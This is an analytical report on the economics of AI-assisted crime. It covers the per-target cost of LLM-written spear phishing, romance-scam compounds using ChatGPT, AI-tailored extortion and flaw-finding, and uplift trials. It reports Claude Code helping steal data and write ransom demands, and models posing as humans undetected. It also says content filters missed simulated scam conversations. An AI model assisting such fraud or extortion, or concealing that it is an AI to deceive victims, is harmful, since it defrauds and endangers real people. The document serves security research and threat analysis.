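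When targets are scarce, therefore, writing emails by hand is more profitable once a click is worth more than that, even though each click costs far more. The earlier profit model's estimates of a click's value, from $0.82 to $10.74, lie on both sides of the lower figure. A click by someone who can approve a company's payments could be worth much more than either. An attacker can also combine the methods, sending automated emails to most of the list and handwritten ones to the few people who are visibly rich or powerful, the victims Herley expected targeted attackers to choose.

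The $4.30 crossover is a rough estimate. With only 100 handwritten emails, the true click rate could be from 17% to 33%, which would put the crossover between about $2.60 and $9 (own calculation). A senior phishing researcher also wrote all the emails, and few people with those skills work for $5.47 an hour. Czybik and colleagues treat the handwritten emails as an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve. If a model matched their 24% click rate at the same three cents per email, a click would cost about 12 cents and attackers would have no reason to write emails by hand.

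The same calculation shows whether tailoring is worth the extra cost over a generic email, which costs almost nothing to write. Among people about whom public information was available, generic emails drew 5.3 clicks per 100 sent and automated spear phishing drew 10. Each additional click from tailoring therefore cost about $0.65 (own calculation), slightly less than even the lowest earlier estimate of a click's value.

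These figures exclude the fixed cost of building the software, comparing models, training one of them to write better emails, and setting up senders and domains. Czybik and colleagues call the technical effort moderate but don't estimate its cost. If it came to $16,120, as in the earlier profit model, a criminal who attacked only one university would spend about $4 on the tool for each of the 4,010 emails, more than 130 times the running cost of three cents. The tool saves $0.61 per target compared with writing emails by hand at the lower wage, so it would take about 26,500 targets to recover the $16,120 through savings alone, or about 2,300 if the programmer also earned $5.47 an hour (own calculations).

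### Social media, workplace details and text messages

Three other research projects published in 2026 examined personalized phishing outside university email. None sent a phishing message to an unsuspecting person, and each counted a smaller part of the attacker's costs than Czybik and colleagues did.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used five language models to write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They then asked 70 other people to rate how suspicious small samples seemed on a five-point scale. The models' emails averaged 2.75, and real phishing emails from an industry database averaged 4.44. Participants who saw the models' emails gave ordinary business emails an average of 3.11, slightly more suspicious than the phishing. But the business emails came from the archives of Enron, which collapsed in 2001,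 and a stranger's old office mail may look odd out of context. The raters were also not the phishing emails' intended targets and could not tell whether the personal details were right.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that each email costs $0.002 to $0.004, about a tenth of the Braunschweig figure. This covers only the model's fee for turning details already collected into an email. It excludes the cost of gathering the posts, having a model describe the pictures, and delivering the email. The estimate may be too low even for the model's fee. At the prices they quote, $10 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $30 per million written, GPT-4's average email would cost about $0.012 (own calculation). They also counted only 60% to 94% of attempts as successful, depending on the model, so a usable email costs somewhat more than an attempt.

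The missing research stage probably costs little too. Posts after the first few added little new information, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough. The emails used only one or two true details about the target, and the models made up most of the rest. This fits the Braunschweig finding that a few facts can be as useful as many. They argue that because writing the emails is so cheap, the attacker's main difficulty becomes delivering them, for example getting past spam filters, but their estimate leaves out the cost of delivery.

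*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey at Brigham Young University in Utah to examine how much difference each additional detail makes. The researchers showed 180 American workers eight emails each, which GPT-4o had written using four levels of information. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose what they would do with each one.

| Information available to the model | Would open the link |
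|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the top level differed clearly from the bottom one. Participants knew they were judging phishing and may behave differently at work, so the differences between levels are more informative than the percentages. Taken at face value, adding a coworker and a project to the other details raised the click rate by 6.7 percentage points. Finding those two details is therefore worthwhile for an attacker only if it costs less than about 7% of the value of a click, or about 34 cents for a $5 click (own calculation).

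The coworker and the project are also the hardest details to find from outside. Participants supplied these themselves in the survey, so no research was needed and the facts were correct. An attacker's model will make mistakes, which can make an email less believable. A third of the participants' comments about personalization were about details that had this effect, usually because they were wrong or vague. For instance, one person who did not write lesson plans received an email about them.

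Personal details may also help attackers by making people less likely to report the email. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while more would simply have deleted it. If real employees behave the same way, security teams would hear about a tailored campaign later, and the attacker could reach more people before anyone blocked the sender.

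For the group's other project, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024; journal version August 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues gave 25 people 12 text messages each, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. The participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the students to a 16-point advantage for GPT-4.

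News coverage was more definite. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported in *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones, and that AI matched or beat humans in 80% of cases. In the journal version, GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better with seven, and six were ties. Counting ties, GPT-4 matched or beat the students for 72% of participants, and the students matched or beat GPT-4 for 52% (own calculation).

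KSL also reported that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to draw a click as those from a generic organization. In the workplace survey, the stated click rates for those two kinds of email were 47.3% and 31.0%, a ratio of 1.5 (own calculation). The survey contains a ratio of about 2.3, but that ratio compares the odds of clicking at the highest and lowest levels of information.

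The text-message project doesn't report the cost of either method, but the human labor can be estimated from its figures. Ninety-nine students spent about 15 minutes each and submitted 363 messages, of which 246 were good enough to use. That is about six minutes per usable message, or $0.55 at $5.47 an hour (own calculation). The time is close to the seven minutes in Braunschweig, even though the students did no research. The targets had supplied details of their jobs, hobbies and recent posts in a survey, which an attacker would have to find first.

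## Romance scams and the labor of long conversations

A person can write a tailored email in a few minutes, but a romance scammer poses as a friend or lover and talks with the victim for weeks before asking for money. Most of the per-target cost is therefore the labor of conversation. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, where many workers are victims of human trafficking. Language models can hold this kind of conversation, and the syndicates use them in the compounds every day. The syndicates have still kept their workers, at first because forced labor cost less than a model.

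For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds between 2022 and 2025 and ran an experiment that tested a model against stand-ins for human scammers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

### Three stages, two kinds of worker

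The scam often begins with a text that seems meant for someone else or a message from a fake dating profile. Workers ask about the person's job, city, family and investment experience, and their team decides whether to continue. In the second stage, a worker follows a playbook to build trust, writing to the victim daily for weeks or months under an invented identity.

Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior operator takes over, steers the victim to a fake investment platform, shows invented profits and presses for larger deposits. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

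Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors drew and staffing figures that the division's personnel staff confirmed. About 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract describes this as "87% of scam labor," but the shares may differ outside this division.

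The tools cost little by comparison. One survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, sold for just over $200. The identity documents behind a fake profile cost $70 to $100.

### What the workers used ChatGPT for

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. The insiders were not a random sample, so we can't conclude that every compound used it, but other accounts also describe AI use in compounds. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, saw criminals use AI there.

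Workers routinely used ChatGPT to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far, copying text between it and their chats. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described more ambitious uses, such as trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. No insider described a compound that had fully automated trust-building.

These uses lower the per-target cost but still require a worker. Translation also lets a compound target more victims and recruit more workers, since workers no longer need to speak the victim's language.

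### The price of a captive worker

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying per use for API access, which lets software send requests to a model.

Part of the explanation is how compounds pay for labor. Amerhauser and Thill (2025) found in *The Business of Exploitation* that many workers receive little or no base pay, though some reportedly get a commission. Compounds also trap workers in debt by overcharging them for food and medicine, and collect ransoms from some workers' families. The syndicates still pay recruiters, rent, utilities and bribes.

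In the earlier rule p × q × v > c, a commission reduces v, the payoff from a success, but adds nothing to the cost of a failed attempt. Recruitment and rent costs rise with the number of workers, not victims, so another conversation costs the compound almost nothing as long as an existing worker has time for it.

A model costs money for every reply because it has to reread its instructions and recent messages each time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a worker sends 1,000 replies a day, and a model would read 3,000 tokens and write 40 for each one. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the model would cost $9.60 a day. A captive worker is cheaper if the scam compound spends less than that per day on the worker's food, housing, guarding and recruitment. If model prices fell by 90%, the model would cost 96 cents a day, and few compounds could keep a worker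 for less.

Some workers may cost far more. Randall Hansen, a migration researcher at the University of Toronto, cites a former worker's estimate that 40% of the people in one compound were there willingly and earned about $5,000 a month. Hansen warns that the figure may be exaggerated. At that pay, a worker would cost about $167 a day, 17 times as much as the model in the example (own calculation), though much of the pay could be commission.

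Evidence from 2026 is more about how scam compounds operate than about prices. It shows that compounds are buying more AI and still recruiting people. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One product generates automated replies on 15 platforms and tracks targets so that one scammer can pass them to another. A second translates more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that helps a worker play a role, such as an expert in a technical field.

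A third product monitors workers' screens and reports on their behavior, which is useful only in a compound that has workers. Di Girolamo relied partly on marketing material and program code, which can't show how often automated replies go out without a worker reading them.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. His supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, and his records list some 50,000 targets in a month.

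That is nearly 1,700 people a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. Even if Koorimannil had cost the compound $5,000 a month, each target would have cost only 10 cents (own calculation), compared with three cents for an automated email in Braunschweig. A syndicate therefore saves little by replacing workers for first contact, and larger savings would have to come from trust-building.

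OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian network whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The network used the model to create fake identities, write and translate messages to targets, advertise "chatter" jobs, and keep records of workers' debts and fines. It was therefore still hiring people to chat even though it already had a capable model.

Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, as model prices fall and police raids make large workforces harder to keep. The first reason is persuasive because a model's price would have to fall only a little in the example above. The second is weaker so far, because the syndicates have responded to raids at least partly by moving. According to ABC News, satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in the fall of 2025.

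### A week of chatting with a hidden model

A cheap model is useful for building trust only if people come to trust it. To test this, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, a person and an automated agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support. Both partners followed a friendly, platonic plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

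Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the model higher scores for overall trust than the human (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about seven times in 1,000). More people also installed an app at the model's request (46%) than at the human's (18%).

Those percentages represent ten and four of the same 22 people, who each received both requests. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, compared with about 18% if none of them did (own calculations). The evidence for greater trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater compliance.

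The human and the model also recommended different apps with different pretexts. The human's was a puzzle app and the model's was a productivity app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred one to the other. No money was at stake, and agreeing to try a free app is weak evidence of whether someone would hand over their savings.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, often, the desperation of forced labor. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several praised its attentiveness. The experiment may therefore have compared an attentive model with busy staff. But a model can also give an attacker's targets constant attention at low cost, which a worker with 100 other chats can't do.

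The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have kept talking by choice. Ten of the 32 dropped out, for reasons that included lack of time or interest. In a real scam, many targets escape because they lose interest. The experiment lasted a week, which is shorter than the weeks or months a romance scam usually takes but longer than the four days that Koorimannil had.

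When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. Alternatively, the signs may have been noticeable to anyone who looked for them, in which case a timely warning might help, although choosing between two partners is easier than judging a single stranger.

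The experiment supports only the conclusion that a model from early 2025 could build trust over a week at least about as well as a lightly trained person. That is enough for a syndicate to save on labor. Safeguards would have added little to the cost. When the researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as people, the models' replies did not disclose that they were AIs in any of 300 tests. Three companies' content filters also detected none of 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, because friendly messages contain little for a filter to flag.

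### The limit set by extraction

Senior staff still carry out the extraction. Insiders said it was too important to leave to a machine, because one mistake can waste weeks spent building trust. This limits how much a syndicate can gain from automating the first two stages.

In the division of 300, about 261 people worked on first contact and trust-building and 39 did everything else. If models did the work of the 261 for nothing, and the 39 handled as many victims as before, output per remaining worker would rise by a factor of 300 / 39, or about 7.7. If models only cut the labor in the first two stages by a factor of s, the gain would be:

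1 / (0.13 + 0.87 / s)

Halving the labor spent on chatting multiplies output per worker by 1.8, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies output by 4.6. Even if chatting took no labor at all, output would be only 7.7 times as high (own calculations).

If the senior operators are already busy, the syndicate saves on labor but takes money from the same number of people as before. To rob more people, it has to find more of these operators or have each of them work faster.

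Counting workers also overstates the savings, because senior staff cost more. Amerhauser and Thill report that compound managers receive higher pay and a share of the proceeds. If each person in the 13% costs five times as much as a chat worker, that group accounts for 43% of the labor bill. Automating the chat work at no cost would then reduce labor cost per victim by a factor of at most 2.3 (own calculation).

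Other assumptions would raise the limit on output per worker. The 13% includes managers and technical staff, whose numbers may not have to grow with the number of victims. If half of that 13% could serve an operation of any size, the limit would approach 15 for a very large syndicate (own calculation). Models may also take over parts of the extraction. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT to produce forged documents and a fake trading screen, but people presumably still decided how hard to press each victim, and laundering the money also takes people.

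### Why scammers turn people away

Gressel and colleagues found that workers in scam compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or remain suspicious, because building trust can take weeks. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* had already explained this kind of screening in emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it.

On a website that catalogs such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Naming Nigeria can help the scammer because many people associate the country with this fraud and won't reply. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence that a person has to conduct. The scammer loses time on people who reply but back out before paying. Herley calls them *false positives*, the term for healthy patients whom a medical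 test wrongly flags as ill.

An absurd story immediately drives away most of the people who would never pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would attract more people who eventually pay, but also so many who don't that the scammer's profit would fall.

The earlier profit rule also applies to each person who replies. If a payer brings in $100 and a conversation costs $10, the conversation is worth having only if the person has at least a 10% chance of paying. If the conversation costs $1, a 1% chance is enough.

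How many more people this draws in depends on how well the scammer can spot likely payers. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of the population would pay, and the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time when shown one of each. The table applies that example to 100,000 people. The first row uses Herley's result for a gain nine times the cost, and the other rows extend his model to cheaper conversations (own calculations).

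| Cost of a conversation | People drawn in | Payers among them | Conversations per payer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,630 | 340 | 5 | $17,700 |
| $1 | 18,800 | 818 | 23 | $63,000 |
| $0.10 | 64,700 | 985 | 66 | $92,000 |

When the cost of a conversation falls from $10 to $1, the number of people who pay the scammer grows by a factor of 2.4, but the number drawn into a conversation grows by a factor of almost 12. About 97% of the additional people never pay. If conversations cost nothing, the scammer would have no reason to turn anyone away. People who never pay may still spend weeks confiding in someone who doesn't exist, a harm that isn't counted in figures for stolen money.

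Models could also improve the screening, for instance by estimating people's wealth from their messages. If the scammer could tell payers from non-payers 99% of the time, they would draw in 5,900 people at $1 per conversation, instead of 18,800 (own calculation). That is still more than three times as many as at $10 per conversation with the poorer screening.

### When replies are cheap and closers are scarce

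Herley's model has a single cost per conversation, but a scam compound pays for both the chatting and the time of the senior operator who takes over later. If only the chatting becomes cheap, the syndicate has less reason to screen people at first contact but just as much reason to screen them before the handover. By then it knows far more about them, including their work, their savings and how much they trust the scammer.

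Operators with limited time would presumably choose the richest and most trusting people from this larger pool. The number of people in long deceptions could then grow much faster than the number who lose money, and the average loss would rise. This follows from Herley's reasoning and the staffing of the compounds, but no one has yet measured it.

Koorimannil's targets fit the first part of the prediction. They included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a security guard in Poland. A syndicate looking only for wealth would be unlikely to choose them. But one worker's records can't show whether the compound had become less selective, or how many of these people it would have dropped after a few messages.

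When replies cost little, scammers can also afford to talk to skeptics and no longer need an absurd story to repel them, so opening messages should become more believable. People who have learned to recognize fraud by its absurdity would then find it harder to spot.

Language models also partly weaken one defense. Herley proposed flooding scammers with plausible targets who will never pay, as some hobbyists already do by luring scammers into pointless conversations. These conversations are expensive for the scammer when a person has to write the replies, but a model can continue them for very little money. Decoys would now do the most damage if they lasted until the handover, where they would take up a senior operator's time.

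## Tailored extortion and attacks on little-used software

Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, have traditionally treated every infected computer alike. Almost everyone wants their files back, and searching each computer for something more valuable would take too much labor. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do that searching, and whether they could find flaws in software with so few users that criminals had little reason to attack it. The models mostly succeeded. The researchers thought the attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but within months that judgment was out of date for attacks on companies.

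### Before and after the break-in

Carlini and colleagues compare attacks with a simple equation:

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding and building the exploit

An exploit is a way to break in through a software flaw. The last term is the attacker's fixed cost. The first term includes the per-target cost, because whatever the attacker spends on turning a break-in into money reduces the profit from that break-in.

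Before a break-in, an attacker can tailor the attack to the software or person they must get past. Afterward, they can tailor the theft or threat to what is on the computer. Tailoring beforehand costs money for every target, including those the attack fails against. An attacker who waits until after the break-in spends that money only on victims whose computers they already control, so they can afford to spend far more on each one.

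| Experiment | Tailoring | Term it changes | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 150 people's email for passwords and card numbers | After | Profit per exploit | $60–100 |
| Searching the same email for compromising relationships | After | Profit per exploit | Several thousand dollars |
| Searching 680 recorded phone calls | After | Profit per exploit | Up to $15 |
| Making a transfer from a logged-in bank account | After | Profit per exploit | $3 |
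| Checking 200 browser extensions for flaws | Before | Cost of finding the exploit | $270 |

In the bank test, the model navigated the menus and forms of an unfamiliar website to send $500, and the fee for using the model was less than 1% of that amount. The real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would have stopped the theft.

Tailoring after a break-in can also reduce fixed costs. With one set of instructions, a model changed the login code on five kinds of web server to capture passwords. Without a model, a criminal would have to write a separate tool for each kind.

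### Reading the mail of 150 people

Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron to stand in for the contents of hacked computers. An older Google tool for detecting sensitive data processed the emails for $1.50. It found about 300 passwords, but almost a third of the items it flagged were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and fewer than 5% of the items it flagged were wrong. Processing the emails with the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. That is 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with one cent for the older tool (own calculation).

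The researchers estimate that the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40 or a credit card number more than $4.48. They caution that people emailed passwords more often in Enron's time than they do now.

Models have a larger advantage in other languages. When the team translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords in each, while the model's count changed by no more than 6%. A criminal using older tools would have to adapt them to each new language, which is another fixed cost that a model removes.

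In the second search, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It combined clues spread across many messages and correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a coworker. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and processing all 150 people's mail this way would cost several thousand dollars.

If the total is $3,000, the search costs $20 per person. If the affair is the only secret worth selling, the search costs $3,000 per secret. To cover the model's fees, a blackmailer who expects half of such victims to pay must then collect $6,000 from each one who does (own calculations). Few ordinary people would pay that much, which supports the researchers' view that the attack was too expensive in 2025.

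The phone calls were much cheaper to search because there was less material, about 23 hours in total. The language model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. Paying someone to listen to all the calls at $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage in the phishing profit model, would cost about $126, more than eight times as much as using the language model (own calculation).

Rare secrets are expensive to find even when each search is cheap. The team had a model search a million random images from the web at about a cent each, and only 12 contained sensitive financial information. That is more than $800 per useful image (own calculation). As with the dogs' names, the cost per success has to include the failed searches.

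### Two hundred browser extensions

Finding a flaw takes roughly as much work whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. To study little-used software, Carlini and colleagues randomly chose 200 Chrome extensions (small programs that add features to the web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and report any flaws.

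The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them of high severity. Dividing the $270 in fees by each count gives the following costs (own calculations):

| Result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Extension checked | 200 | $1.35 |
| Flaw reported | 54 | $5 |
| Flaw confirmed | 19 | $14 |
| High-severity flaw confirmed | 3 | $90 |

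Ninety dollars is a low price for a serious flaw, but each flaw exposes fewer than 1,000 people. The researchers doubted that the attack would be profitable, because companies with millions of users pay outsiders an average of only $501 for reporting a flaw of this type. If reaching a million people is worth $501, reaching 1,000 is worth about 50 cents (own calculation). But companies set these rewards themselves, and a criminal might steal far more.

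Elsewhere, Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker who spends $1,000 on finding a flaw needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit. If the threshold is 4,000 users, each user is worth 25 cents to the attacker, and a flaw that costs $90 to find breaks even at 360 users (own calculation). At that value, some of these extensions would be worth attacking. The experiment did not measure how much a criminal could earn from each user.

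### The labor of checking

The $270 doesn't include the researchers' time. They checked the 54 reports themselves because the model could not yet produce a working demonstration of each flaw, and they didn't publish how long this took. In the email search, they explicitly assumed that a person could filter out the model's mistakes for free.

For the passwords, this assumption makes little difference. The older tool flagged roughly 430 items and the model roughly 630. If a person paid $5.47 an hour spends a minute on each item, the model's longer list adds about $18 in labor, or six cents for each additional password (own calculation).

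For the extensions, however, labor could cost more than everything else. If each report takes an hour to check, at the engineer's rate of $62 an hour assumed in the phishing profit model, the total rises from $270 to about $3,600, and the cost per serious flaw rises from $90 to about $1,200. At 25 cents per user, the attacker would need more than 4,800 users to break even, several times as many as any of these extensions had. Checking only the 13 reports that the model placed in the most serious categories would reduce the cost to about $360 per serious flaw, but the attacker would still need more than 1,400 users (own calculations).

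Under these assumptions, cheaper models would barely lower the cost of finding a serious flaw. Even if the model were free, checking all 54 reports would keep that cost above $1,100. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes candidate reports from validated findings and argues more generally that the price of a working exploit need not fall to the cost of running a model.

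The objection has weakened since 2025 because models now do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose AI agents retested each suspected weakness to see whether it gave real access. Chinese-speaking spies had a model write exploits, try them on the spies' own copies of the target product and revise them until they worked. People still reviewed the results in the operations Anthropic studied, but their work no longer has to grow with every false report.

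Models have also become much better at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

Little-used software may stay vulnerable for longer than a major browser, even if each flaw in it is worth less. Mozilla fixes the flaws that researchers report, but only one of the extension developers whom Carlini and colleagues contacted replied and repaired the flaw. Still, an attacker who can find flaws in a major browser has less reason to attack an extension that has 800 users.

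### The same attacks at lower prices

Model prices can fall quickly. GPT-4o mini was more accurate at the password search than the original GPT-4, for less than a hundredth of GPT-4's 2023 launch price. At that launch price, the $60 to $100 search would have cost at least $6,000 to $10,000, or $40 to $67 per person (own calculation).

Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. If prices kept falling at those rates for the 19 months from May 2025 to December 2026, they would now be 3.2 to 36 times lower. The table divides the 2025 costs by those factors, again taking $3,000 as the price of the search for relationships (own calculations).

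| Model fees | 2025 | Late 2026, slow fall | Late 2026, fast fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching one person's email for relationships | $20 | $6.30 | $0.55 |
| Finding the one affair among 150 people | $3,000 | $940 | $83 |
| Checking one extension | $1.35 | $0.42 | $0.04 |
| Finding one high-severity flaw | $90 | $28 | $2.50 |

These are projections from a trend. They apply only to models that match those of 2025, since the best models of 2026 may cost as much as their predecessors did. The range is also too wide to settle whether blackmailing ordinary people over their email would make money. It still looks unattractive at $940 per secret, but at $83 it could be profitable even if most victims refused to pay.

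Some criminals avoid paying for models by using stolen AI keys, which are codes that charge usage to the owner's account. Anthropic found that one group used a key stolen from a victim for about three weeks of further attacks, and that a politically motivated hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys can be resold, so an attacker who uses one still gives up something of value. Owners can also cancel a key once they notice the charges, which limits the supply. But while a key works, each additional target adds almost nothing to the attacker's bill.

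### Demands fitted to the victim

Fees that would make blackmailing an individual unprofitable can be trivial when extorting a company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. That is an average of less than two days per organization.

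The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had helped steal, rather than locking the victims' files. Claude analyzed each victim's financial records to suggest a ransom, and wrote notes that cited the victim's financial figures, number of employees and industry regulations. It also drew up alternatives in case the organization didn't pay, such as selling the data or extorting individuals who appeared in it. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher.

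Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. If just one of the 17 victims had paid $75,000, the income would have averaged about $4,400 per victim, enough to cover a $3,000 search for every victim, as thorough as the most expensive one at Enron (own calculation).

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype with even lower costs, about $0.70 in model fees per run. The software uses a language model to examine a victim's files, choose an attack and write a personal ransom note. The $0.70 figure may be too high, since it implies about $30 per million tokens, ten times what Carlini and colleagues paid for Claude to read the same amount of text. It also leaves out the cost of breaking in and collecting the money. *Ransomware 3.0* argues that such software would make smaller victims worth extorting, which is plausible if those other costs fall too.

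In 2026, Anthropic reported larger operations, in which attackers used models mostly to help tailor the break-in. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to work out how each victim's systems were set up. After breaching one software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Russian-speaking criminal, who had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using a single method with slight changes for each.

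Some gangs say they have built their own tools for the later stage. Samusenko (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI Extortionists"), relays findings from the Russian security firm Positive Technologies about a gang called TITAN. TITAN advertises a system that sorts stolen documents, looks for the most damaging ones and signs of tax evasion, and calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly pay. The system supposedly processes up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour on the gang's own computers.

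If all of that were plain text, the system would have to read almost 50 million tokens a second (own calculation). Presumably, either TITAN has exaggerated or its system skips most of the files. Leaked chats from another gang, The Gentlemen, are better evidence of criminals' interest, because the members were not advertising when they discussed using their own models to find valuable files.

### Whether tailoring raises the payment

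Carlini and colleagues expected tailored blackmail to increase the profit from each break-in. So far there is more evidence for lower costs than for higher payments. Anthropic concluded from its 2026 cases that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves potential payoffs "largely unchanged," which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking.

Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that, for companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. They expected only modest gains from choosing stolen data better. Their estimates may be too low for the tailoring described here, because the experts were partly judging how far a model's skill at technical tasks such as cryptography would carry over to extortion.

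Tailored threats could still bring in more money by persuading more victims to pay. A company with good backups can refuse to pay a criminal who locks its files, but backups don't stop the criminal from publishing its secrets. In the profit rule, tailoring would then raise the conversion rate instead of the payoff.

Extortionists may also need to check a model's output less than other users do, because a threat can be frightening without being accurate. *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) cites lawyers at the firm Kennedys, who said that established gangs had begun sending victims AI-written analyses of their legal risks. The practice was a few months old and not yet widespread. One analysis quoted the maximum possible penalties regardless of what kind of data the gang had taken.

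A vague or mistaken threat does the gang little harm unless the victim recognizes the bluff. The victim has to check the claim, often before its investigators know what is missing, and may rush into notifying people whose data was never stolen. An accurate threat has a drawback for the gang, because the folders it names show the victim's investigators where to look.

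## Uplift trials and Google DeepMind's attack-cost tests

AI companies and government evaluators run their own tests of misuse. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform with a language model against how well a separate group performs without one. Google DeepMind has proposed splitting an attack into stages, finding the expensive ones and testing whether a model makes them cheaper. This is closer to measuring per-target cost, but DeepMind's published results are still mostly about which puzzles a model can solve. A trial could directly measure the cost of attacking one more victim, with far less work than the largest uplift trial in biology.

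### Meta's hacking trial

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people hack (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, spent an hour attacking a practice computer with the help of a search engine. They then had an hour to attack a different computer with both a search engine and the model. The researchers counted how many of four stages each person completed, from finding the target's running services to taking full control.

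The 31 novices completed 32 stages without the model and 39 with it, and none of them took full control in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer stages with the model. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Everyone in the trial also worked without the model first, so it was not a randomized comparison of working with and without one. Meta randomized only which computer came first. Practice may have helped people in the second hour, and time pressure may have hurt them if the session ran late. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers in case the observers wanted to see them in full. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and draw no firm conclusion about the model's effect.

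Meta tested spear phishing without any human targets. One model played the attacker and another played a victim whose job, background and interests were randomly generated. A judge model scored 250 of these conversations for each attacking model. Four people also rated the models on ten cases, using a persuasion scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90 and Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62.

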